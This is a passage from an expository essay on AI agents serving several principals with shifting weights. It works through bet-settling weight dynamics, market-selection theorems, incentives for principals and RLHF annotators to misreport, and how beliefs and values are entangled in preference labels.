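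These are worst cases, but for RLHF the loss can be this large with as few as three possible replies. The limit of η/2 on every rule requires more replies when η is large, because choosing uniformly among m replies gives the best one with probability 1/m and so never loses more than a factor of m. Surprisingly, the bounds imply that the potential loss grows as annotators become more consistent. When η is small, the probability of choosing one reply over another rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so the average of many labels reveals the average difference, but when η is large, strong and weak preferences produce nearly the same labels.

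Both sides of the dispute can cite distortion. A defender of voting rules can point out that a rule with no access to utilities achieves the best possible guarantee about their sum. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the guarantee allows a large loss, and that it would be better to find out how much people care. The analysis also relies on the contested assumption that people's utilities are comparable, because it gives everyone the same 0-to-1 scale and the same η. Neither the labels nor Harsanyi's theorem can justify this assumption. The guarantee that a Condorcet winner will win doesn't require comparing utilities, and anyone with the votes can check it.

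More informative feedback could narrow the gap. An even split in single comparisons could come from general indifference or from two opposed camps. Asking each person the same question twice would help distinguish the two, because people in the camps would repeat their answers while indifferent people would change theirs about half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions on how preferences depend on the replies' features, two comparisons per annotator can identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then optimise any welfare function of those preferences. Response times may also indicate how strongly someone feels.

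Even someone who knew every principal's exact utilities would still need to choose axioms to decide between P, Q and R in the table above. Harsanyi's weighted sum also rests on axioms, including that the group obeys expected utility theory. A group that maximises the product of expected rewards, or the lowest expected reward, can still reach a Pareto-optimal result, but it would sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible results, which expected utility theory forbids. Someone who thinks tossing a fair coin for a prize is better than giving it to either person will see that as a reason to reject the axiom.

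## How far the weights move and whether the losing principal stays

Under shifting weights, a principal's influence depends on whose predictions come true, unlike an annotator's influence on a reward model. An agent that runs for years will compare its principals' forecasts thousands of times. In his 2020 interview with Filan, Critch described such an agent as settling "a little bet" at every time step, so that the priority of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs "goes down and down and down". Before Alice and Bob commit to such an agent, they will want to know how quickly either could lose most of the weight, and what would then keep the loser from pulling out.

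### The drift of the weight ratio

Suppose the robot records each day whether it rains. The days are independent and the true chance of rain is 70%. Alice puts it at 70% every day and Bob at 60%, and their weights start out equal. A wet day multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. A wet day adds 0.154 to the log of the ratio and a dry day subtracts 0.288, so the average daily change is

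0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288 ≈ 0.0216.

After n days the ratio is typically near e^(0.0216n). That is about 9 to 1 after 100 days and 100 to 1 after 213.

The general formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a forecast q fits the true frequencies p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(o) ln[p(o)/q(o)],

where the sum runs over the possible observations. It is zero if the forecast matches the frequencies and positive otherwise. The average change in the log ratio is Σ p(o) ln[q₁(o)/q₂(o)], where q₁ is Alice's forecast and q₂ is Bob's. Adding and subtracting Σ p(o) ln p(o) turns this into D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁), which is Bob's divergence minus Alice's. If Alice's forecast is exactly right, the speed depends only on how wrong Bob is:

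| Bob's forecast | Average daily change in the log ratio | Days until Alice typically leads by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.00024 | 19,600 |
| 65% | 0.0056 | 820 |
| 60% | 0.0216 | 213 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 56 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 14 |

Doubling Bob's error makes the ratio drift almost four times as fast, so a small disagreement barely changes the weights for decades, while a large one gives one principal almost all the weight within weeks.

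These are typical figures, and luck can hide the drift for a while. With Bob forecasting 60%, there is about a 16% chance that he has more weight than Alice after 100 days, because he leads if 65 or fewer days are wet. The chance falls to about 6% after 213 days and well below 0.1% after 1,000. Bob also expects the log ratio to move in his favour, by 0.0226 a day, so he and Alice each sign up expecting to lead by about 9 to 1 after 100 days.

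The principal who gains weight need not be right. If the true probability is 70%, Alice says 80% and Bob says 60%, both are off by ten points, but her divergence is 0.028 and his is 0.022. The divergence is larger for a forecast that is too close to certainty than for one that is too cautious by the same amount. Bob's weight therefore grows, though slowly, and is typically 100 times Alice's after about 700 days.

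The weights can also become very unequal when the two principals are equally accurate. If the true chance of rain is 50%, Alice says 60% and Bob says 40%, the log ratio of their weights has no drift, but it moves up or down by 0.41 every day. After 100 days there is roughly a 60% chance that one of them has more than nine times the other's weight. The lead will eventually change hands, and will keep changing hands for as long as the robot runs.

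### Whether the loser's weight falls to zero

So far Alice and Bob have repeated the same forecast every day. Someone who learns from the record loses much less. Suppose Bob starts by treating every possible frequency of rain as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule. If 70 of the first 100 days are wet, Alice leads by about 9 to 1, as before. But if 7,000 of the first 10,000 days are wet, she leads by only 87 to 1. If Bob had stuck to 60%, the ratio would be a number with 94 digits. The learner's daily forecasts are soon almost as good as Alice's, so his later losses are tiny, but their total still grows without limit.

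The losses can also stop. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a short list of possible frequencies that includes the true one. Alice gives the true one a prior probability of 50% and Bob gives it 10%. After a long record, the probability each gave to the observations is close to that prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observations under the true frequency. The second factor is the same for both, so the ratio of Alice's probability to Bob's settles near 5 to 1. Bet settling therefore shifts all the weight to one principal only if the other's prior excludes the true frequency or is spread much more thinly around it.

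A principal's worst mistake is to assign zero probability to an observation that then occurs. Its weight is a running product of the probabilities it assigned to what was observed, so a single zero makes the weight zero permanently, however well the principal predicts afterward.

### The same result in markets

Economists asked a similar question about investors long before Critch asked it about machines. According to the market selection hypothesis, trade moves wealth towards people with accurate beliefs. Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in 1992 that this could fail, because accurate forecasters may save too little or invest too cautiously to gain wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among traders who discount the future equally and choose their own savings, the accurate ones prosper and the market drives out the inaccurate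 ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, where a trader's long-run survival depends only on how their beliefs and discount factor compare with those of the others.

The conditions are fairly strict. In the version in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a finite number of traders live forever and share a single good, whose total supply stays between two fixed positive limits. Each trader gains less from each further unit of consumption, but gains so much from the first small amount that nobody ever consumes exactly nothing. Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on anything that might happen, using securities that each pay one unit if a particular event comes next and nothing otherwise.

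An efficient allocation in this economy maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each by the trader's own beliefs. Regrouping the sum by history, as in the cake example, shows that at date t after history h it maximises

Σ λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · Pᵢ(h) · uᵢ(cᵢ).

Here λᵢ is trader i's initial weight, βᵢ the discount factor, Pᵢ(h) the probability the trader gave to the history, and uᵢ(cᵢ) the utility of current consumption. Apart from the discount factor, the weights are the same as in Critch's theorem. Economists had this formula for dividing goods more than a decade before Critch proved it for every task that a POMDP can describe.

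Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, ln β − D(p‖q), and prove that the consumption of any trader whose index is below the highest one tends to zero. Suppose Alice forecasts rain correctly and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Bob says 60% and has a discount factor of 0.98. Her index is about −0.051 and his is about −0.042, so Bob ends up with nearly everything. A shared agent would behave the same way if its principals had those discount factors.

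If traders have logarithmic utility and equal discount factors, their shares of total wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities for competing hypotheses do. The market price of a security that pays out if it rains is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by wealth. Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner". For example, if Alice puts the chance of rain at 70%, Bob puts it at 60%, and they have equal wealth, the price is 0.65. It moves towards 0.70 as Alice's share of the wealth grows.

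A policy can give different instructions for every history, so choosing one is like trading in a complete market. The comparison is weaker for what a principal receives as their weight falls. In a market where traders have logarithmic utility, the one with the smaller weight still consumes a third of the goods at a weight ratio of 2 to 1. If the robot divides one cake a day using the earlier utilities (20 for half and 30 for the whole), Bob gets no cake once Alice's weight is more than twice his. With forecasts of 70% and 60%, the ratio typically passes that point after about 32 days. In a task where one action suits both owners, Bob could lose almost all his weight without noticing any change.

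The agent also influences what it observes, while the traders in these models do not affect which events occur. If the cake were in a box, Alice and Bob would each give up as much as 7 units of utility to have the robot look at the colour first, because each values the bet at 27 and a split at 20. An agent with shifting weights may therefore use its principals' resources to settle bets between them, as Joe and Bob did when they cut open the pillow. The market theorems also assume an infinite horizon, while an agent with a fixed horizon may stop long before anybody's weight becomes negligible.

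The market results fail when some bets are impossible. Blume and Easley give an example where two traders can save only by buying one asset. One trader knows that the asset will double their money at each date, and the other believes that it will triple it. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the accurate trader has no security for betting against it. The accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from a half at the first date to about 2% by the eleventh. Alice and Bob are in a similar position if they can choose only from a short menu of instructions, and influence need not go to the better forecaster.

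Selection can also fail when the total supply has no upper limit or can shrink towards zero. The shape of each trader's utility function then matters too, and a trader with worse forecasts can end up with almost everything. This could be relevant if the principals expect the AI to make them many times richer.

### The experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested an agent with shifting weights in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid world from the OpenAI Gym test collection. The agent moves north, south, east or west, and can always see where it is. Principal 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach another goal and believes the ice is slippery, so that 20% of moves carry the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

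The only thing hidden from the agent is the result of the imaginary coin toss, so the probability it assigns to Principal 1's side is that principal's share of the weight. Desai and colleagues computed a policy with point-based value iteration, a planning method that finds good actions at a sample of possible probabilities, here 331 of them, and uses those to cover the rest. They then ran the policy in both kinds of world.

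In the world without slips, the agent first headed for Principal 2's goal in the top right corner. Each successful move had a probability of 1 by Principal 1's beliefs and 0.8 by Principal 2's, so it multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25. By frame 9 the agent had made eight successful moves in a row, which multiplied the ratio by 1.25⁸, or about 6. It then turned downwards and went to Principal 1's goal. If the weights had started equal, Principal 1's share of the total weight at the turn would have been about 86%.

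In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had given that a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to Principal 2's goal. If Principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of a slip, with the same directions equally likely, the first slip would have multiplied the ratio of the weights by 20 in Principal 2's favour, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

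Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect as the agent progressed. At each point along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations from the agent's current position and weights, in the world the loser believed in, and averaged the reward. In the world without slips, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9 and fell sharply once the agent turned. In the slippery world, Principal 1's expected reward collapsed at the first slip.

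The difference in timing follows from what each principal believed. Principal 2 thought a slip could come at any step, and one slip would have won the whole bet. Principal 2 gave eight successes in a row only a 17% chance, so the run looked like bad luck that was about to end. Principal 1 had no such hope, because no later observation could restore Principal 1's weight.

The experiment confirms that a standard planning method can produce the behaviour that the theorem describes. It is weak evidence for anything more, because it consists of two runs of one policy on one small grid, with no comparison against an agent with fixed weights. The referees' reports on Desai and colleagues' paper included requests for more varied tests, and one referee pointed out that the problem has very few states. The losing principals in the simulations also had no way to act on their disappointment. In 2020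 Critch told Filan that individuals in several research groups had taken an interest in the framework, but that it had not led to much further work. A web search found no later implementation.

### Why the loser might leave

The simulations were meant to address a practical worry. Desai and colleagues note that the promise of a compromise may persuade people to build a shared agent, but that they "may be tempted to end cooperation" once they expect little more from it. The traders in the market models face the same temptation. All of them, even those who vanish, receive an income at every date. A trader with a steady income can vanish only by handing over nearly all of it, date after date, to pay for old bets, and the theorems assume that traders keep paying.

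Bob, the losing principal, has nothing to offer Alice in a renegotiation except a promise not to leave. At each history, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the principals' conditional expected utilities. This is the same condition for Pareto optimality that applied at the start, with the current weights in place of the initial ones. So as long as both weights are positive, no change to the rest of the policy can help Bob without hurting Alice, according to the beliefs they now hold.

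The exception is a weight of exactly zero, at which the agent may neglect the loser even when helping would not make the winner worse off. The principals can fix this in advance by having the agent break ties in the loser's favour.

To see what the threat of leaving does to the original bargain, suppose that either owner can walk away after seeing the cake's colour and still obtain something worth x, where x is at most 20. A policy that keeps both of them in must then give the loser at least x. By mixing a split with giving the winner the whole cake, the robot can provide exactly x for the loser and 30 − x/2 for the winner. Each owner is 90% sure of winning, so each expects

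0.9(30 − x/2) + 0.1x = 27 − 0.35x.

The owners make the full bet if leaving is worth nothing, and split the cake evenly, with no bet, if leaving is worth 20. Before they see the cake, both owners would therefore like to give up their right to leave, although the one who loses the bet will want that right back after seeing it.

The right to leave later can also stop them from cooperating at all. Suppose again that, before signing, each could buy a smaller cake worth 22. They will share the robot only if 27 − 0.35x is at least 22, so x can be at most about 14.

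How soon the losing principal wants to leave depends on what he has learned. If Bob still insists the chance of rain is 60% after falling behind by 9 to 1, he expects the weights to be level again in about 96 days. His mistaken confidence lowers his weight, but it also gives him a reason to stay. A Bob who has learned from the record knows he will not catch up, so he may leave sooner even though he has lost less.

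Critch told Filan that people and computers can also revise their beliefs by thinking, without seeing anything new, and he considered the framework's failure to deal with this a major shortcoming. If Bob realises after a month that his original forecast was careless, the agent will still adjust his weight according to that forecast, because it uses the priors that he and Alice stated at the start.

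Filan suggested that an AI that rewarded people for knowing more would also reward something like insider trading or fooling others, and that this would not be stable. Critch agreed and said the papers did not really address it. The theorem treats the principals as people who choose a policy and then disappear. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually remain in the agent's environment, and they leave to future work cases where principals keep some control over the agent.

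The owners could build the commitment into the agent, so that neither could switch it off or change it alone. This would preserve the value of the bet, but it would make a faulty agent harder to correct, and the loser would have to live with the result for as long as the agent ran. Critch told Filan that he hoped society would not "lock the entire future" into an arrangement that leaves huge numbers of people with no say in what AI does. He also feared the alternative, in which separate systems lead to wars or battles over standards.

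### Limiting what a principal can lose

A milder approach is to limit the loss so that the loser has less reason to leave. A floor on the weights is an unreliable way to do this, because a weight has no fixed relation to what a principal receives. In the cake example, raising any share of the weight below 10% to 10% would achieve nothing, because Bob gets no cake at any share below one-third. With a floor just above one-third, the robot would split every cake, which would end all betting and lower each owner's expected utility from 27 to 20.

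Slowing the bets down has a similar defect. The agent could take the square root of every forecast probability, which would halve the drift of the log ratio. With forecasts of 70% and 60%, Alice would typically lead by 100 to 1 after 426 days instead of 213, but Bob would still lose nearly everything in the end. In the cake bet, a red cake would shift the weights from equal to 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and Alice would still get the whole cake.

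Capping the stakes gives a more predictable result. The agent that bet with 30% probability, to keep two nations from racing, did this with a random draw. A robot that divides one cake a day needs no draw, because it can bet on every second cake, for example, and split the rest. The table shows the average utility per cake:

| Share of cakes in the bet | Each owner expects | Loser gets if always wrong | Total for both |
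|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| 75% | 25.25 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 10 | 35 |
| 25% | 21.75 | 15 | 37.5 |
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The expectations in the second column assume that the owners are 90% sure of opposite colours for each cake, and that the robot bets on each cake separately, without carrying weights over to the next. Each unit guaranteed to the loser lowers each owner's expected utility by 0.35 units, the same rate as in the formula for leaving. The robot is no longer Pareto optimal ex ante because, by their own forecasts, both owners would prefer a larger bet. But the total rises as the stakes fall, whatever the colours turn out to be.

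Financial markets have similar limits. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) compare market structures when traders' beliefs differ, including ones with borrowing limits or transaction costs. They argue that restrictions on trade can be desirable. A strict borrowing limit works much like a cap on stakes, because traders who cannot pledge their future income cannot lose it in a bet.

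The principals could also reduce their disagreement before they sign. Critch and Russell suggest they might share information in exchange for adjustments to the initial weights. If Alice has ten years of rainfall records, Bob could offer her a slightly larger initial weight in exchange for access to them. He would then lose less weight to her later, and she would gain weight for her knowledge at the start instead of through a long series of bets.

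Sharing information also has an ex ante downside. If Alice and Bob come to agree about the cake's colour, a robot with equal weights splits the cake. If they can still buy smaller cakes worth 22, they will then be better off apart and no longer want to share the robot. Similarly, two nations choosing between a joint AI system and a race might find the joint system attractive because they disagree. Resolving the disagreement could remove their reason to cooperate, unless they also come to agree about how dangerous the race would be.

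## Whether beliefs and values can be learned separately and reported truthfully

Even if Alice and Bob share what they know before they sign, somebody still has to tell the robot what each of them believes and wants. Shifting weights, pooled beliefs and the no-betting test all require separate figures for beliefs and values. People may have reasons to misstate both, and their choices usually reflect both together.

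### Disagreement that survives discussion

Critch assumes that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on. He calls the assumption critical because people still learning about each other's views will revise their own as they bargain.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of the probabilities they now give to some event, then those probabilities are equal. The two people may have seen quite different evidence.

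To prove this, suppose Alice's 90% for red and Bob's 10% are common knowledge, and let C stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Alice may have seen any of several things consistent with C, but each must lead her to 90%, or her 90% would not be common knowledge. Someone who had the shared prior and knew only C would average over those possibilities and also arrive at 90%. Averaging over the things Bob may have seen gives 10% in the same way, which is a contradiction because a single prior gives only one probability for red given C.

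In Mongin's urn, for example, if Alice draws a white ball and Bob a black one, Alice first puts the chance of an even number of white balls at 10% and Bob puts it at 90%. Once they have heard each other, both put it at 0%.

Lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of Aumann's conditions fails. The principals may have had different priors, one of them may not be updating correctly, or each may doubt that the other is honest. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies "stubborn" disagreement, which comes from different priors, and contrasts it with a tradition going back to Harsanyi and Aumann, in which people's beliefs differ only because their information does. If that tradition is right, rational principals who talk for long enough should end up with the same probabilities, and the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem would then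 be sufficient.

A problem that Critch calls information trade arises before principals have finished sharing what they know. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, his 10% gives her a reason to lower her 90% rather than bet against him. If a robot settled a bet between the two people at the urn based on their first answers, Bob would lose influence because of an error that one remark from Alice would have corrected.

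Critch suggests, as one option, that each principal state a probability as a function of the other's, so that a program can look for a stable pair. Suppose Alice would settle halfway between 90% and whatever Bob ends up with, and Bob would settle halfway between 10% and whatever she ends up with. The only stable pair is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. They still disagree, but each now values the cake bet at 19, less than the 20 they would get from a split, so neither wants to bet. The method does not always give a single answer. If each adopted the other's figure, any shared number would be stable, and Critch leaves open how to choose among several stable pairs.

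### The gain from lying to the robot

Suppose now that discussion is over and that Alice's initial weight is 0.17, just below the 2/11 at which she would get the whole of a red cake. If both owners report honestly, the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one, so Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. But if she reports 99% for red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's after a red cake is

(0.17 × 0.99)/(0.83 × 0.10) ≈ 2.03.

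This is more than 2, so she gets all of it. Her true expectation rises to 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob's falls from 29 to 27. Any report above about 97.6% would have the same effect. If the cake is green, she loses nothing by lying, because Bob would have got all of it anyway.

Bob can lie too, and his best lie is to hide how much he disagrees with Alice. If he reports 50%, Alice's weight after either colour is at most 0.17/(0.83 × 0.5), or about 41% of his, whatever she reports. So he gets the whole cake every time, and his expected utility is 30.

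With equal initial weights, both owners have a reason to hide their disagreement. This table gives their expected utilities by their true beliefs, with Alice's first, for different reports of the chance of red:

| | Bob reports 10% (honest) | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% (honest) | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

If Alice claims to be unsure, she keeps enough weight after a green cake to get half of it, and she still gets all of a red one. She is better off reporting 50% whatever Bob does, and the same is true of him. If both lie, the robot splits the cake and they miss out on the bet they both wanted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of the bet might welcome the result, because the total rises from 30 to 40, but the robot would split the cake only because both owners had deceived it.

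Critch ranks incentive compatibility, the requirement that principals benefit from being honest, as the second hardest of his six open problems. He adds that Alice might overstate what she could get without Bob so that Bob offers her a larger initial weight.

### Rules that make honesty safe

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities, whatever the others report. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, identify the strategy-proof rules for a group choosing a plan that specifies an outcome for every state of the world. They assume at least three possible outcomes and no payments, and they require the rule to choose a plan if it is everyone's favourite.

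Every rule that meets these conditions chooses some member's favourite outcome in each state. Reported beliefs can affect who decides in which state, but how much anyone likes their second or third choice never matters. In the cake example, the rule could fix in advance that Alice decides about a red cake and Bob about a green one. It could let Alice decide about the colour she thinks more likely and leave the other to Bob. Or it could assign one colour to each owner and swap them if both say they would prefer the other. Rules for larger problems can combine such arrangements for different groups of states, but the outcome in any one state depends on the preferences of at most two people.

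The swapping rule can produce the cake bet from honest reports. If the robot first assigns green to Alice and red to Bob, both ask to swap, and neither could do better by lying. But the robot would carry out the same bet even if half a cake were worth 28 to each owner, when both would prefer to split the cake because they value the bet at only 27. Bahel and Sprumont prove that the only strategy-proof rules that always choose an ex ante Pareto-optimal plan are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite plan always wins.

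Beliefs can play an even smaller role if the available outcomes depend on the state. For example, if the robot could cut a red cake but not a green one, a strategy-proof rule would have to assign the colours without using the owners' forecasts.

These results are less discouraging for a household than they sound, because they require the rule to work for every possible ranking of the outcomes, including one in which Alice most wants Bob to have the whole cake. If everybody knows that each owner wants more cake, other rules may be strategy-proof. Bahel and Sprumont note that more rules are typically available when groups use lotteries to divide private goods.

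However, the swapping rule only works if people can see that lying would not help them. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require this to be obvious, meaning that the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of any lie. Under the swapping rule, if Alice is honest, Bob might choose the outcome she likes least in his state, and if she lies, he might choose her favourite. The paper proves that only dictatorships pass this stricter test.

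Payments can also encourage honest forecasts. Bahel and Sprumont mention proper scoring rules, which pay people according to how well their forecasts turn out and give them the highest expected payment for reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, a forecaster who believes p but reports q loses S(p − q)² on average, where S is the size of the stakes. In the first cake example, Alice gains 9 by raising her report from 90% to just above 97.6%. To deter her, S would have to be about 1,540, roughly fifty times what a whole cake is worth to her. Scoring rules work best when forecasters care little about what the agent does with their forecasts, but principals usually care a great deal.

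Pooling beliefs also doesn't guarantee honesty, even if everyone has the same values. In an example by Chambers and colleagues, two people with the same attitude to risk invest a common fund that both want to grow. They split it between two assets, each of which pays in a different state. Each asset's share of the fund equals the average probability they report for its state. Suppose Alice believes that the first state has a 60% chance and Bob believes 80%. Each wants the average to match their own belief, so Bob exaggerates upwards and Alice downwards, until he reports 100% and she reports 20%. The average is then 60%, Alice's own belief, whereas honest reports would have given 70%.

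In this example, the pooled probability is always the median of the two true beliefs and 50%. If Alice and Bob believed 90% and 10%, they would report 100% and 0%. The average would still be 50%, but the reports would exaggerate their disagreement. For larger groups, Chambers and colleagues show that when people report strategically to a linear pool, the average matches the odds in a betting market where everyone has equal wealth and is risk-neutral.

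### Annotators who misreport

Annotators can misreport too, since they may care how the finished model behaves. An and Du describe annotators who understand the aggregation rule as strategic agents. The earlier example with 51 and 49 annotators shows how misreporting could work under the Borda count, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit follows. The majority ranks the outputs A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A, so B wins with 149 points to A's 102. If the 51 falsely rank B last, their favourite, A, wins with 102 points to C's 100 and B's 98.

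*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two published methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences. One maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator and the other maximises social welfare. Neither is strategy-proof. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy from the welfare-maximising method almost worthless to the group. In the paper's example, the dishonest annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by claiming to care about a feature of the outputs that matters to nobody.

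They also prove that, without further assumptions, a strategy-proof method with k annotators can guarantee at most 1/k of the best attainable average reward. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options. In some cases, either approach serves almost everyone badly.

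Their remedy is to fit a separate reward for each annotator and take the median weight on each feature. If three annotators' weights on a feature are −1, 2 and 5, the mean and the median are both 2. The third annotator could raise the mean to 17 by claiming a weight of 50, but the median would stay at 2. The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data.

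This reduces the incentive to lie but does not remove it, and the remaining incentive shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons. The method avoids the 1/k limit by assuming that policies can change the average level of each feature independently. This seems a strong assumption for text because, for example, longer replies tend to be more detailed.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) attributes the opportunity to manipulate RLHF to randomness in people's labels. When annotators' choices are random, with probabilities that depend on how strongly they prefer one output, they can misreport that strength. If labels become fully consistent, annotators can lie only about which output they prefer, and RLHF approaches a strategy-proof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because inconsistent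 labels are also their main evidence of the strength of people's preferences.

Developers could also pay labelers to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to elicit honest subjective answers when nobody can immediately check them. Even with honest labels, the developer would still have to work out what they mean.

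### Beliefs and values in a single label

Critch expects that a machine will have to learn its principals' utilities, and probably their priors, because utility functions are notoriously hard to write down. But the same behaviour often fits several combinations of beliefs and utilities. Suppose the robot sees Alice carry the garden cushions indoors on Friday evening, which takes 1 unit of effort. She would do this if she thought rain 90% likely and valued dry cushions at 2 units, or if she thought rain 10% likely and valued them at 18, because the expected benefit in both cases is 1.8 units, more than the effort.

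The same problem arises with labels. Suppose two annotators, Ann and Bob, compare two replies to a question about town planning. One recommends a new building rule, and the other recommends no change and is worth 0 to both of them. Ann owns her house and Bob rents his. If the new rule makes house prices rise, it is worth +10 to Ann and −14 to Bob, and if it makes them fall, the values are reversed. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that prices will rise, and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. Ann's expected utility from the rule is

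0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 14 = 5.2,

and Bob's is the same. Both therefore prefer the reply that recommends the rule. If these utilities were scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, each annotator would choose it more than 99% of the time, and the unanimity condition would require the reward model to rank it higher.

But the rule makes them worse off by 4 in total, whichever way prices move. If both thought a rise and a fall were equally likely, each would expect a payoff of −2 and would choose the recommendation only about 12% of the time. Their agreement is spurious unanimity, and the labels would look the same if both people simply liked the rule.

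The standard model of preference training, which Dong and colleagues also use, gives each annotator a single hidden utility for each reply. Very different people can have the same one:

| Annotator | Chance of a rise | Value if prices rise | Value if prices fall | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 10 | −14 | 5.2 |
| Someone who thinks the odds are even | 50% | 15.4 | −5 | 5.2 |
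| Someone who doesn't care about prices | Any | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

More comparisons of the same sort wouldn't help, because each new reply has its own consequences, so it adds more unknowns than it resolves. Even if Ann could choose among every possible bet on house prices, her choices would reveal, for each state, only the product of her probability and her utility. To separate the two, the developer would have to assume, as Savage did, that a prize is worth as much to her when prices rise as when they fall.

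The developer could instead ask Ann and Bob how likely they think a rise is. It could also spell out the consequences in the comparison, for example by asking each of them to choose between no change and a new rule that has already made prices rise. With both kinds of data, and some measure of how strongly each annotator feels, the developer could calculate that Ann would favour the rule only if the chance of a rise were above 58%, and Bob only if it were below 42%. No shared forecast satisfies both, so the rule fails the no-betting test. This calculation does not require comparing Ann's utilities with Bob's, but it does depend on honest forecasts and on someone having thought to ask about house prices.

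*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) also accounts explicitly for what happens next. It studies people who compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. A person may prefer a clip because they like what happens in it or because they expect it to lead to something good. For example, someone watching chess may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen only because they expect this to help win the game. The paper therefore models a clip's score as the sum of the rewards for the steps shown and the value the person places on the state where the clip ends. Their beliefs about the future affect only the second part. Given two axioms, any rewards that fit the person's choices under this model also express their real goals, even if their beliefs are wrong.

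Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on choices by two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believes the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so overvalues the other corners. The method recovered the same goal from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had a larger effect on choices, and faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because the values of the end states then cancelled out.

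That shortcut doesn't work for ordinary comparisons of chatbot replies, because each reply leaves the user in a different position. The annotator's label then combines what they think of the text with what they expect to follow from it, without separating the two. Comparisons that spell out the consequences of each reply are more like comparisons of clips with a common ending.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) report that annotators' labels depend on how capable they believe the trained agent will be. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer, safer road. An annotator who expects the finished system to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, and one who expects mistakes should prefer the long road, even though both want the car to arrive quickly and safely.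 In a human study, the researchers used simple priming to change participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities, and their preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount. In simulations, training usually worked best when the annotator's beliefs about the agent were close to accurate, and often worked less well when the annotator assumed the agent would act perfectly.

Some labels may not reflect settled beliefs or values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions, so they would not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more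 than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that developers should check whether answers reflect genuine preferences before asking how to combine them.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

Some preference-training methods give certain annotators more weight than others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) comes closest to weighting them by predictive accuracy. A platform such as a navigation app asks workers which of two statements is right, for example whether Route A is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, and each worker answers with a probability. The platform trains the language model on a weighted average of these answers. It later checks the answer against other data, such as road sensors, and adjusts each worker's weight according to their accuracy.

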